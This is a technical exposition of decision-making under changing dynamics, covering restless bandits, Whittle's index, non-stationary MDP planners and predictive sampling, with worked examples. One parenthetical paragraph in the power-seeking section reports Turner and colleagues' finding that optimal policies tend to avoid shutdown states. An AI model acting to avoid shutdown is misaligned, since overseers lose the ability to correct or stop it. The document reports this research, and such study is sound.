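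Monitoring becomes more attractive when it is cheaper. Liu, Liu and Ahmad (2013), in *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access*, let the user check more channels per slot than she can transmit on. Say that she may check two and use one, and that her best channel has a belief of 0.8. The second check adds to her reward only if the first channel turns out bad, which has probability 0.2. Checking a channel at 0.5 instead of one at 0.6 therefore costs her 0.02, where it would cost 0.1 if she could use both. For positively correlated channels over a finite horizon, their theorem guarantees that greed is optimal up to a discount factor of

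$$\left(\frac{1-p_{11}}{1-p_{01}}\right)^{k-1}$$

when she checks $k$ channels and uses one. With $k=2$ and the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, this is only 0.25. Greed may well remain optimal beyond that limit, since the condition is sufficient and not necessary, but their numerical examples include optimal policies that deviate from it.

The greedy policy loses much more when the arms differ. Suppose one arm is the channel with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the other is a slow but dependable line worth 0.6 in every slot. After the first bad result on the channel, the greedy user switches to the line and earns 0.6 per slot forever, because her belief that the channel is good stays below 0.5. The best policy uses the line for four slots after each bad result and tries the channel in the fifth, when the belief has recovered to 0.46. Each trial gives up 0.14 in expected immediate reward, but if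 the channel turns out to be good, the user can stay on it at 0.8 per slot until it fails. Her overall average is about 0.644.

### Whittle's index

To decide when to try the channel, the user needs to know how good a dependable line would have to be for her to choose it instead. Whittle proposed in 1988 calculating this value for each arm separately and ranking the arms by it. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) sets out the steps.

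In the original problem, the agent must pull exactly $M$ of $N$ arms in every round. Whittle first relaxes this constraint, requiring only that the agent pull $M$ arms per round on average over time. Every policy that satisfies the original constraint also satisfies the relaxed one, so the best average reward in the relaxed problem is an upper bound on the average reward of any policy in the original.

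He then replaces the average constraint with a price. The agent receives a subsidy $\lambda$ in each round for each arm that she leaves alone. The arms no longer compete for her attention, because the sensible treatment of one arm depends on the others only through $\lambda$. The large problem splits into $N$ small ones, each of the form

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[r(X,A)+\lambda(1-A)\right],$$

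where $X$ is the arm's state, $A$ is 1 if the agent pulls the arm and 0 if she rests it, and $r$ is the expected reward. At the right $\lambda$, the separate solutions together pull $M$ arms on average.

An arm is indexable if raising the subsidy never removes a state from the set where resting is optimal. This set is empty when the subsidy is low enough and contains every state when it is high enough. Not every arm is indexable, because one pull might move an arm to a state where the agent can then rest it for a long time, and a higher subsidy could then make that pull more attractive. Liu and Zhao rule this out for the channel model by bounding the total time the arm spends at rest under the optimal policy.

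For an indexable arm, the Whittle index of a state is the one subsidy at which pulling and resting are equally good. Whittle's policy restores the strict constraint by pulling, in every round, the $M$ arms whose current states have the highest indices.

The index of the channel at a belief of 0.5 takes one line of arithmetic. Compare resting forever at a subsidy $m$ per slot with one trial. The trial earns 0.5 in expectation and forgoes $m$. With probability 0.5 the channel is good, and the user then stays until it fails, which takes five more slots on average, each worth $0.8-m$ more than resting. After a bad result she goes back to the subsidy for good, since the belief never again reaches 0.5. The two choices are equal when

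$$(0.5-m)+0.5\times 5\times(0.8-m)=0,$$

so $m=2.5/3.5\approx 0.714$. The dependable line at 0.6 falls short of this, and that is why a user with a belief of 0.5 should try the channel even though its immediate expected reward is lower.

If an arm's state changes only when the arm is pulled, Whittle's index reduces to the older Gittins index. Gittins and Jones showed that pulling the arm with the highest Gittins index is optimal for such arms when the agent pulls one arm per round and rewards are discounted over an infinite horizon. The agent can value each arm separately because an arm loses nothing by waiting, except through discounting. The index includes later payoffs as well as the next one, so the index of a trainee who improves with practice reflects what she will deliver later. Liu and Zhao note that this policy is generally not optimal if unpulled arms change state or the agent pulls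 several arms at once.

### How close the index policy comes

Computing an optimal policy for restless arms is generally infeasible. Fifty arms with three states each have $3^{50}$ joint states, or about $7\times10^{23}$. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. An efficient algorithm is therefore unlikely to exist. Niño-Mora notes that the problem remains PSPACE-hard when the arms' states change deterministically, so the difficulty comes from coordinating many arms that change state even when they aren't played, not from chance. By contrast, the time needed to compute Whittle's indices grows only linearly with the number of arms.

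The index policy achieves this saving but is not optimal in general. For identical channels, Liu and Zhao show that it earns at least a fraction $M/N$ of the optimum, and at least half when the correlation is negative. These worst-case guarantees are weak when the user can check only a few of many channels. For channels that differ, they compute the upper limit from the relaxed problem, and the index policy comes close to it in their simulations.

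Whittle conjectured that his policy becomes optimal as the number of arms grows with $M/N$ held fixed. The reasoning is that chance largely averages out in a large population. If the agent may pull 3,000 of 10,000 similar arms, the number worth pulling at the right subsidy will vary by roughly a hundred from round to round, so the strict constraint differs from the average one by about one arm in a hundred. Weber and Weiss proved in 1990 that for identical arms the two constraints lead to the same optimal reward per arm in the limit. Whether Whittle's policy attains it depends on a further condition.

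When there are very many arms, the share in each state changes almost like a deterministic flow under the index policy. Weber and Weiss's condition requires this flow to have a global attractor, a single point that it approaches from any start. If the shares cycle instead, there are more arms worth playing than the policy can play in some rounds and fewer in others, and the loss may not disappear however many arms there are. Weber and Weiss found examples in which the condition fails and the policy remains suboptimal. They also showed that the condition holds for arms with three states, but Niño-Mora describes it as typically hard to check.

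Much recent work looks for policies that don't need this condition. In *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, Narasimha and Gast (2025) replace the fixed ranking with a policy that, in each round, solves the relaxed problem for the next $\tau$ rounds and carries out only the first step. They prove that its average reward per arm falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{N}$, even if all the arms are different. Instead of assuming an attractor, they assume, roughly, that the state of an arm left alone for long enough stops depending on its starting state. With $\tau = 1$, the policy is a known index policy. In their simulations, $\tau = 5$ was enough to do well on examples that other researchers had built to defeat index policies.

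A finite horizon also removes the need for an attractor, because the shares don't have to settle. *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (Fu, Moran and Niño-Mora, 2026) studies groups of identical arms over a fixed number of rounds, under any policy that responds smoothly to the shares in the limit, including Whittle's. The probability that the population strays from a deterministic path by more than a given amount falls exponentially with the population's size. Such a policy reaches the relaxed optimum in the limit if and only if its path is optimal for the relaxed problem. Whittle's policy may or may not meet this condition, but the paper also gives an algorithm that constructs a policy that does, for a broad family of resource allocation problems.

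It is less clear how much the limit theorems apply to a particular application. In *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback* (Niño-Mora, 2026), a successful transmission proves that a channel is good, but a failure can also happen on a good channel. If a good channel succeeds three times out of four, one failure lowers the believed probability that the channel is good from 0.8 to 0.5 for the next slot, whereas observing that the channel is bad would lower it to 0.2. In the paper's experiments, an index policy typically beat the standard alternatives, often by a wide margin. But its performance could remain well below the upper limit, and tests with two types of channel showed no numerical evidence that the policy approaches optimality as the population grows. The proof of indexability for this model is also still incomplete.

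### What the index adds to immediate reward

The table compares the index with the immediate expected reward for the channel with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The three leftmost beliefs are for a channel last seen bad one, two and three slots ago, and the three rightmost, read from right to left, are for a channel last seen good one, two and three slots ago.

| Belief (immediate expected reward) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
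|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whittle index | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0 |

The index is $b$ below 0.2 and from 0.8 upward. From 0.5 up to 0.8, it is $b/(1-p_{11}+b)$, which Niño-Mora (2026) derives in *Threshold-indexability of restless bandits with real interval state spaces*. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the break-even calculation must also include the user's later return visits.

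The difference is largest at 0.5, where the user is least sure of the channel's state, but it is zero at 0.2 and 0.8, even though she is still unsure there. Observing the channel is useful only if the result can change a later choice. With a subsidy of 0.2, she would pull the channel in every later slot whatever she saw, because her belief that it is good never drops below 0.2. With a subsidy of 0.8, she has no reason to return, because that belief never rises above 0.8. With a subsidy between these values, she stays after a good result and leaves after a bad one.

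The index rises with the belief, so identical channels rank in the same order by index as by belief. Liu and Zhao use this to show that Whittle's policy and the greedy policy are the same for identical channels, and therefore that Whittle's policy is optimal wherever the greedy policy is. Each index still includes the value of news, but this can change which channel ranks first only when the channels differ, as with the dependable line.

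For channels, the index adds only the value of monitoring, because the user's pulls do not affect the channels. If she could see every channel's state without pulling it, the index would add nothing.

Whittle's model also allows arms whose states depend on what the agent does to them, and there the same test can come out differently. Suppose that a mechanic can see at a glance which machines work. A working machine earns 1 per round whether or not she services it. If she services it, it keeps working. If she doesn't, it breaks for good with probability 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a machine that she services forever is worth 10. A broken machine earns nothing, but she can collect the subsidy $m$ on it forever, which is worth $10m$. Skipping one service is therefore break-even when

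$$m=0.1\times0.9\times(10-10m),$$

or $m\approx0.47$. The service brings no immediate reward and no information, so the whole index is option preservation: the mechanic should turn down any other job worth less than 0.47 to keep the machine running.

Playing some arms both reveals their state and changes it. In a public-health program, one of the applications that Niño-Mora's review covers, a phone call might show whether a patient is still taking her medicine and also help her to keep taking it. Her index would combine the value of the information and the value of the help in a single number. To separate them, one would have to recompute the index as if the program already knew every patient's state. The difference between this new index and the immediate reward would be the value of keeping her on the treatment.

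## Planning when the dynamics will change

The mechanic can plan for breakdowns because their probability never changes. When the dynamics do change, an action that is best under the current dynamics can leave the agent in a bad state later. An agent that knows how the dynamics will change can still compute an optimal policy exactly. Most agents don't know this, and planners for them differ mainly in what they use instead of that knowledge.

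### Adding the clock to the state

Suppose the agent knows $p_t$ and $R_t$, the transition probabilities and expected rewards, for every future step. Treat each pair $(t,s)$ of a time and a state as a single new state. Taking action $a$ in $(t,s)$ leads to $(t+1,s')$ with probability $p_t(s'\mid s,a)$, which depends only on the pair and the action. The new process is therefore a fixed MDP, and its optimal values satisfy

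$$V^*_t(s)=\max_a\left[R_t(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_t(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*_{t+1}(s')\right].$$

The last term contains the value of the next state under the next step's conditions, and that value in turn includes the step after it. The agent's choice today therefore accounts for every later change, so it needs no separate rule for hedging.

Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that these processes always have an optimal policy that never randomizes. The policy has a separate rule for each time step, because the best action in a state can change over time. In their tests on a small grid world with changing dynamics, ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state by trial and error, failed to find the optimal path. Versions that took the time step into account found it. If the best action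 in a square depends on the time, a table with one entry per square and action can't represent the optimal policy, however long the training.

Chen and Allen trace dynamic programming under changing conditions to Hinderer's work in the 1970s. They add a discount factor that can vary from step to step and sometimes exceed 1, as long as the sum of the discounts is bounded.

When changes are random but their probabilities are known, the clock isn't enough. The state must also record what has changed so far.

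### Two rooms and a hallway

An agent stands in a hallway that gives a reward of 0.4 per step. It can enter room A, which currently gives 1 per step, or room C, which gives 0. The agent receives a room's reward starting on the step it enters, but it can never leave that room. Between steps, the rooms swap rewards with probability 0.1, and the agent sees whether they have swapped before it chooses. The discount factor is 0.9. The state consists of the agent's location and which room currently gives 1.

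Suppose first that the swap can happen only once. If the agent enters A, it earns 1 per step until the swap and nothing afterwards. The value of entering satisfies $E=1+0.9\times0.9\,E$, so $E=5.26$. If it waits in the hallway and enters C after the swap, it then earns 1 per step forever, which is worth 10. The value of waiting satisfies

$$W=0.4+0.9\,(0.9\,W+0.1\times10),$$

so $W=6.84$. The agent should give up 0.6 per step, possibly for a long time, to keep C available. With a swap probability of $q$ instead of 0.1, the same equations show that waiting is better when $0.4+9q>1$, or when $q$ exceeds 1/15.

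If the swaps recur, the agent should enter A at once. Let $P$ be the value of being in the room that pays and $N$ the value of being in the other. Then

$$P=1+0.9\,(0.9P+0.1N),\qquad N=0.9\,(0.9N+0.1P),$$

which gives $P=6.79$ and $N=3.21$. Waiting one step and then entering the paying room is worth $0.4+0.9\times6.79=6.51$. The agent gains nothing by waiting because tomorrow's offer will be the same as today's: one room that pays 1 now and may stop. This is true for every swap probability, since $P$ is always above 5 and a step's delay therefore costs more than the 0.4 that the hallway pays.

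The risk that A's payoff will drop to 0 for good isn't enough to justify waiting either. If that can happen but C's payoff never rises, entering A immediately is worth 5.26, while waiting one step first is worth 5.02.

| | Enter A now | Wait | Rooms can be left freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent swap | 5.26 | 6.84 | 10 |
| Recurring swaps | 6.79 | 6.51 | 10 |
| A fails and C stays at 0 | 5.26 | 5.02 | 7.16 |

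(Waiting lasts until the swap in the top row and for one step in the other two.)

If the agent can leave the rooms freely, tracking is optimal in all three cases. It earns 10 whenever one of the rooms always pays 1, because the agent moves to that room. Waiting therefore makes sense only when the agent can't undo an action and a change will make another option better than any available now.

The first condition can hold partly. Suppose the agent can leave a room by paying a fee $c$, and the swap happens only once. Entering A and moving to C after the swap is worth $10-0.47c$. This is better than waiting if the fee is below 6.67, two-thirds of the value of a room that pays forever.

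The snapshot planner assumes that current conditions will last. It values A at 10 and a one-step wait at 9.4, so it enters A in every version. This choice loses 1.58 when the swap is permanent and the rooms can't be left, and nothing in the other cases in the table.

### How far ahead to look

Now suppose the agent knows when a single permanent swap will happen. If A will give rewards for exactly $n$ more steps, entering it is worth $10(1-0.9^n)$. Waiting in the hallway and then entering C is worth $4(1-0.9^n)+10\times0.9^n$. The better choice from the hallway depends on $n$, even though the rewards are the same. With nine steps left, waiting is better, at 6.32 against 6.13, but with ten, entering A is better, at 6.51 against 6.09.

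This also limits how much of the future the agent has to know. If today's payoffs are certain to last for ten steps and all later payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent should enter A. Entering A is better even in the worst case for that choice, where A drops to 0 and C rises to 1 right after the tenth step.

Operations researchers call such a limit a forecast horizon. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) cites 1987 work by Hopp and colleagues on non-stationary MDPs, which operations researchers call non-homogeneous. It also cites later studies, by Garcia and Smith among others, of how long a forecast has to be for near-optimal planning.

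Discounting gives a simple rule for any MDP with rewards between 0 and 1. Rewards after the first $n$ steps add at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$ to the discounted total. If one first action leads every other by more than this over the first $n$ steps, no later change can make another action better. In the hallway, entering A leads a one-step wait by 0.6, and $10\times0.9^n$ falls below 0.6 at $n=27$. The rule requires a forecast of 27 steps, when 10 are enough, because it ignores what the agent would lose by staying in the hallway that long.

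A patient agent has to look further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, it needs to know the payoffs for 98 steps instead of 10. An agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward has no forecast horizon here, because a permanent swap a million steps away would still make entering A a mistake.

### Keeping options open in a fixed world

In the example, the hallway's options are worth keeping because payoffs may change. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that keeping options open often tends to be optimal even when nothing changes, meaning that it is optimal for most reward functions given fixed transition probabilities. To define "most", they take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if, for every initial reward function, at least as many of these rearrangements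 favor it over the alternative as favor the alternative over it.

Suppose that, after relabeling states, action $a$ leads to everything that action $a'$ leads to, and perhaps more. Suppose also that the agent can reach those states only by taking one of these two actions. Then $a$ tends to be optimal at every discount factor. The proof is that if a reward function favors $a'$, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives a rearranged reward function that favors $a$. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favor $a'$ can't be in the majority.

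A further theorem shows that agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to end up where they have more cycles to choose from, and tend not to end up in any given state that they could stay in forever.

Turner and colleagues also measure how much a state lets an agent achieve. Their measure averages the best obtainable value over a distribution of reward functions, leaving out the reward of the starting state:

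$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

If the hallway and the two rooms have independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each room has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hallway has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

The rewards 1, 0.4 and 0 can be assigned to the three places in six ways, and an agent that maximizes its average reward ends up in A in only two of them. In those two, however, A gives a reward of 1 forever, and the agent enters it at once and gives up every other option. The theorem is about how many reward functions favor an action. It does not imply that an agent with one particular reward function should accept less reward to keep its options open, as the agent does when it waits for the swap.

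The theorem assumes that the transition probabilities never change, that each state has one fixed reward, and that the policy acts the same way on every visit to a state. A scheduled swap breaks the second assumption, because the reward in A depends on the date. Including the date in the state makes the rewards fixed again, but then no state recurs, so there are no cycles to count. There are also infinitely many states if the clock never stops, while the theory requires a finite number. Recording which room has the reward, instead of the date, avoids both problems. But the count would then include rearrangements of rewards over every combination of location and condition, and most of these rearrangements don't describe a swap.

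(Turner and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that might resist being shut down. They represent shutdown by a state that the agent can't leave, and so conclude that policies with the best average reward tend to avoid it. They note that learned policies are rarely optimal, and expect, but do not prove, that their main conclusions generalize.)

### Planning for the worst change

Lecarpentier and Rachelson study an agent that has no schedule of future changes. At each step it knows only the exact current rewards and transition probabilities, and limits on how fast they can drift. The expected reward for an action can change by at most $L_R$ per step. $L_p$ limits the change in transition probabilities per step, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. In a grid world, a new chance of slipping into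 the next square therefore counts as a smaller change than an equal chance of slipping across the grid.

Their algorithm, risk-averse tree search or RATS, builds a tree of possible futures from the snapshot taken at time $t_0$. Where the agent has a choice, the algorithm takes the best action. Where chance decides, it takes the worst dynamics that could have developed by that date. These have a simple form. The expected reward is lower by $L_R(t-t_0)$, and the transition probabilities are

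$$\hat p=(1-\lambda)\,p_{t_0}+\lambda\,p_{\text{worst}},\qquad \lambda=\min\left(1,\frac{L_p(t-t_0)}{W}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{worst}}$ sends the agent to the worst possible next state for certain and $W$ is the distance between $p_{\text{worst}}$ and $p_{t_0}$. Suppose that a move now always succeeds, that a hole lies at distance 2 from the intended square, and that $L_p=0.5$. RATS then assumes a 25% chance of falling in if the agent makes this move one step from now, 50% after two steps and 100% from four steps on. The agent carries out only the first action of the plan, receives a new snapshot and plans again.

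To keep the search manageable, RATS checks the dynamics at each future step only against the snapshot, not against the previous step. The dynamics in its tree can therefore change more between steps than the limits allow, which makes the plan more pessimistic than the true worst case. Even so, each extra step of depth multiplies the computation by up to the number of states times the number of actions.

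Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on the grid with two goals, where RATS heads left and the snapshot planner heads right. The reward is 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling into a hole, and the discount factor is 0.9. As a side becomes slippery, a move left or right can send the agent up or down instead, and the probability of each rises to 0.45. They varied how the slipperiness was divided between the two sides and searched six steps deep, far enough for every run to end. The snapshot planner did well when only the left side became slippery and badly when only the right side did, while the return of RATS varied less.

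In the worst 5% of runs, RATS had a higher average return than both the snapshot planner and a planner with full knowledge of the future. It could outperform the fully informed planner because that planner maximized the average return over all runs, even though some runs went badly. RATS had no more information about the present than the snapshot planner and did not predict the likely future, so its gains came from caution. When the left side became slippery, that caution hurt its performance.

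In the two-room example, a planner that allows for a swap at any step can be too cautious because it ignores how likely a swap is. It values entering A at only 1, since the room might stop giving rewards immediately, while the hallway guarantees 4, so it waits. Waiting happens to be correct when a single permanent swap has probability 0.1. But the planner also waits when that probability is 0.01, where entering A is worth 9.17 and waiting only 4.50. If swaps can recur, it never enters either room and collects 4 instead of 6.79.

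### Forecasting how well a policy will do

Chandak and colleagues extrapolate a trend rather than plan for the worst case. In their setting, the agent acts over a series of episodes, such as days of treatment for a diabetic patient, and the MDP changes slightly between episodes. Their algorithm, Prognosticator, predicts how well a given policy would perform under the new dynamics without predicting the dynamics themselves.

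It first estimates how a candidate policy $\pi$ would have done in each past episode $i$, when the agent was in fact using some other policy $\beta_i$. The estimate is

$$\hat J_i(\pi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^tR_i^t\prod_{l\le t}\frac{\pi(A_i^l\mid S_i^l)}{\beta_i(A_i^l\mid S_i^l)},$$

where $S$, $A$ and $R$ are the recorded states, actions and rewards. The product gives a reward more weight if $\pi$ would have been more likely than $\beta_i$ to take the actions that led to it. The algorithm then fits a curve to these estimates over time, extends it into the future, and adjusts the policy to raise the forecast. If the agent can update its policy only every few episodes, the algorithm maximizes the average forecast over that whole period.

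Suppose that one policy would have scored 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the last three episodes, and another 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A straight line through each set predicts 0.5 for the first policy and 0.6 for the second. The algorithm prefers the second, although it would have done worse in every episode so far. For three points, the forecast is

$$-\tfrac23\hat J_1+\tfrac13\hat J_2+\tfrac43\hat J_3,$$

so a poor result in the oldest episode counts in a policy's favor. A method that averages past results, even one that gives recent episodes more weight, can never rank these two policies this way.

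Chandak and colleagues ran three simulations: insulin dosing for a patient whose sensitivity to insulin varies, recommendations to a user whose interests follow a seasonal cycle, and movement toward a goal that keeps moving. They compared two versions of Prognosticator with a method that learned only from the latest data and one that weighted all past data equally. For each method and simulation, they tried 2,000 combinations of settings and reported the best. When the environment did not change, all the methods did about equally well on recommendations. As the environment changed faster, the two comparison methods quickly got worse in the recommendation and moving-goal tasks, while both versions of Prognosticator held up better.

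Insulin dosing was harder, because the dose can take any value and the estimates of past performance become very noisy. The basic version of Prognosticator did no better there than the method that weighted all past data equally. A second version, which gives more weight to the episodes most relevant to the candidate policy, did well at every speed of change.

These gains came from prediction, since all the methods could draw on the same kind of experience and only Prognosticator extrapolated a trend. The algorithm also does some monitoring. Chandak and colleagues reward the policy for staying partly random, in part so that the agent notices improvements in states it would otherwise stop visiting. The results were sensitive to the size of this reward, because the policy adapts slowly when the reward is too large and the later estimates become unreliable when it is too small.

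The approach assumes that every policy's performance changes smoothly and that the agent's actions don't affect how the environment changes. In the two-room example, A's payoff is 1 at every step before the first swap, so extrapolating the trend would predict 1 again and the agent would enter A, as the snapshot planner does. Preserving options from one episode to the next also has no benefit in Prognosticator's setting, because the agent's starting position in each episode doesn't depend on what it did in earlier ones.

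### Acting while the model catches up

After an abrupt change, an agent may have to act before it has had time to learn a new policy. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, give the example of ambulance dispatch when unexpected congestion makes the old policy unreliable. They assume that the agent has an updated simulator but little time to use it. It can run a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and spends more of them on the actions that look promising. With little time, the results are noisy. The old policy's values are precise but describe the old conditions. Pettet and colleagues therefore choose the action with the largest

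$$\alpha\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+(1-\alpha)\,G(s,a),$$

where $Q_{\text{old}}$ is the old value, $G$ is the estimate from the search, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

If old values are off by at most $\epsilon$ and search estimates by at most $\delta$, the method picks the best action whenever $\alpha\epsilon+(1-\alpha)\delta$ is no more than half the gap between the best and second-best actions. To bound $\epsilon$, they add up the absolute changes in the transition probabilities for each state and action. If this sum never exceeds $\eta$ and rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, then $\epsilon$ is at most $\gamma\eta R/(1-\gamma)^2$. They acknowledge that this bound is weak. With $\gamma=0.9$, $R=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, it allows an error of 9 when all values lie between −10 and 10.

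In one experiment, the agent balances a pole on a cart. When gravity rose to about five times its original strength, the old policy scored 22, the search alone scored 779, and the combination scored 2,500, the highest score reached on this task. The agent chooses $\alpha$ by trying several values in short simulations, which took 80 seconds, while retraining the old policy's network took 430. On two other tasks, the method helped only by picking the better of its two parts. The combination did exactly as well as the search alone at walking along a cliff after the ground became slippery, and no better than the old policy at landing a spacecraft in wind.

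These gains came from faster tracking. The method maximizes expected reward under current conditions, without planning for further change or giving extra weight to bad outcomes.

*Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the agent has an updated simulator. The agent knows only that a change has happened and has to learn the new dynamics by acting. The paper's algorithm, ADA-MCTS, trains a neural network to predict the result of each action and estimate two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from a lack of data about a particular state and action, and more experience can reduce it. The other comes from randomness in the environment.

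Each time the tree search simulates a move, ADA-MCTS compares both of the new model's uncertainties with the old model's. If neither is too much higher, the search uses the new model's prediction. Otherwise it assumes the worst next state possible under the old model. The agent is therefore cautious in unfamiliar parts of the environment and maximizes expected reward in the parts it has learned.

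Luo and colleagues tested this on a frozen lake with holes, a path beside a cliff, and a version of Lecarpentier and Rachelson's grid with an extra hole. At first, moves went as intended with probability 0.7, and this probability then changed once. The table gives average discounted rewards for some of the new probabilities. "Search" is ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, and the old model is the agent's estimate of the dynamics before the change.

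| Test and new probability | Search, true model | RATS, true model | Search, old model | RATS, old model | ADA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Cliff, 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Cliff, 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Lake, 0.4 | −0.88 | 0.40 | −0.89 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Lake, 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Lake, 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.78 |
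| Grid, 0.4 | −0.70 | −0.66 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.64 |
| Grid, 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Grid, 1.0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.18 |

ADA-MCTS did better than RATS with the true model in 16 of the 18 settings that Luo and colleagues report. They mention only one exception, but their results contain two, on the cliff and on the lake when every move goes as intended. Several of the other differences are smaller than the reported error. RATS was also at a disadvantage because Luo and colleagues let it search only three steps ahead, since a deeper search took hours per decision. Even at that depth, RATS needed 20 to 25 seconds per decision, compared with 4 to 7 for ADA-MCTS.

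To separate the sources of the gain, Luo and colleagues also tested a version of ADA-MCTS that was always cautious and never learned the new dynamics. On slippery ice or a slippery cliff path, this version did much better than ordinary search with the old model, so much of the gain there came from caution. As the ground became firmer, ADA-MCTS overtook the cautious version because it learned that moves had become reliable, so that part of the gain came from tracking. On the grid, where every route runs close to holes, the three methods did about equally well except when every move went as intended.

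The dynamics in these tests changed once and then stayed the same, so a perfect planner with the true model would get the highest possible expected reward by planning only for present conditions. ADA-MCTS did not have the true model, but it did better in 11 of the 18 settings than ordinary search that had it. The ordinary search must therefore have chosen poor actions even with correct information, and on slippery ground the caution of ADA-MCTS made up for such errors. This benefit of caution is not evidence that an agent should prepare for future changes.

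## How quickly information goes out of date

When payoffs keep changing, an agent has a reason to explore more, because its old observations become unreliable sooner, and a reason to explore less, because whatever it learns will also be out of date sooner. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) study the second effect in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*. It depends on information durability, their term for how much a reward observed now changes predictions of later rewards. Observations never lose their relevance in a stationary bandit, but in a changing one durability can differ from arm to arm, and an agent that ignores durability can do almost as badly as possible.

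### Two coins

Suppose an agent tosses one of two coins at each step and earns 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.99. The second coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. After each step, with probability 0.99, a new coin, chosen the same way, replaces the second coin. The agent knows all these probabilities but can't see when the second coin is replaced.

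One toss reveals which type the second coin is, but this knowledge is nearly worthless by the next step. The probability of heads is then 0.505 if the last toss was heads and 0.495 if it was tails. The best policy is never to toss the second coin, and this policy earns 0.99 per step.

Thompson sampling, introduced in Thompson's 1933 paper, does much worse. It pulls each arm with the probability that the arm is currently the best, given the observations so far. To do this, the algorithm draws one set of mean payoffs from the posterior distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In a stationary bandit, the draws vary less as evidence accumulates, so the algorithm gradually stops pulling poor arms.

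The draws for the second coin never converge. At every step, the draw is 1 with a probability of at least 0.495, and 1 is higher than 0.99, so Thompson sampling tosses this coin about half the time and averages about 0.745 per step. Liu and colleagues prove that its average can't reach 0.75.

More coins make the loss larger. Suppose there are 999 coins like the second one, but each replacement has only a 1% chance of being a coin that always lands heads. At least one of Thompson sampling's draws for these 999 coins will almost certainly be 1, so it tosses one of them, which usually lands tails. Thompson sampling then earns less than 0.02 per step, while tossing the first coin would still earn 0.99. Liu and colleagues bring the gap as close to 1 as they like by varying the probabilities and the number of coins.

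Researchers have adapted Thompson sampling to changing payoffs by giving old rewards less weight, using only recent rewards, or restarting after they detect a change. Liu and colleagues point out that these versions still toss the second coin. The changes are meant to improve estimates of current payoffs, but in this game Thompson sampling already uses exactly the right probabilities. It does badly because it gives up reward for information that it can't use.

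### When exploring breaks even

Now let the replacement probability be $q$ instead of 0.99, and suppose the agent has a long horizon and doesn't discount. In a trial, the agent tosses the second coin until it lands tails, then goes back to the first coin. Compared with staying on the first coin, the agent gains an average of 0.01 on each heads and loses an average of 0.99 on the tails that ends the trial.

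If the agent has left the second coin alone for long enough, the trial starts with heads half the time. After each heads, the next toss is tails with probability $q/2$, so a run of heads lasts $2/q$ tosses on average. Since only half the trials have such a run, the average number of heads per trial is $1/q$. The trial's average net gain is therefore

$$\frac{0.01}{q}-0.99,$$

which is positive only if $q$ is below 1/99. Starting a trial sooner after a tails would only lower the chance of heads, so above this rate no trial is worthwhile.

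If the agent already knows that the second coin has just landed heads, it should toss that coin again as long as $1-q/2$ is more than 0.99, which means $q$ is below 1/50. When $q$ is between 1/99 and 1/50, the agent should use this information if it has it, but should not give up expected reward to get it.

The break-even rate depends on how good the known coin is. If it pays $p$ on average, the same argument gives $q=(1-p)/p$, which is 1/9 for $p=0.9$ and 2/3 for $p=0.6$. (For the radio channel, where $q=0.4$, this gives $p\approx0.714$, the Whittle index at a belief of 0.5.)

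### Predictive sampling

Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm, predictive sampling, that explores less when information is less durable. At each step it does the following:

1. It draws a complete sequence of future rewards for every arm, starting with the next step, from its current beliefs.
2. It calculates each arm's expected reward at the present step as if it knew that this future would come true.
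3. It pulls the arm with the highest result.

Thompson sampling has the same structure but draws the arms' current mean payoffs instead of their future rewards. In a stationary bandit, the two algorithms choose arms the same way, because an endless sequence of future rewards would reveal the mean. But if an arm changes quickly, its future rewards reveal little about its present reward. The result of the second step then stays close to the arm's ordinary expected reward, so the arm is rarely chosen because of a lucky draw.

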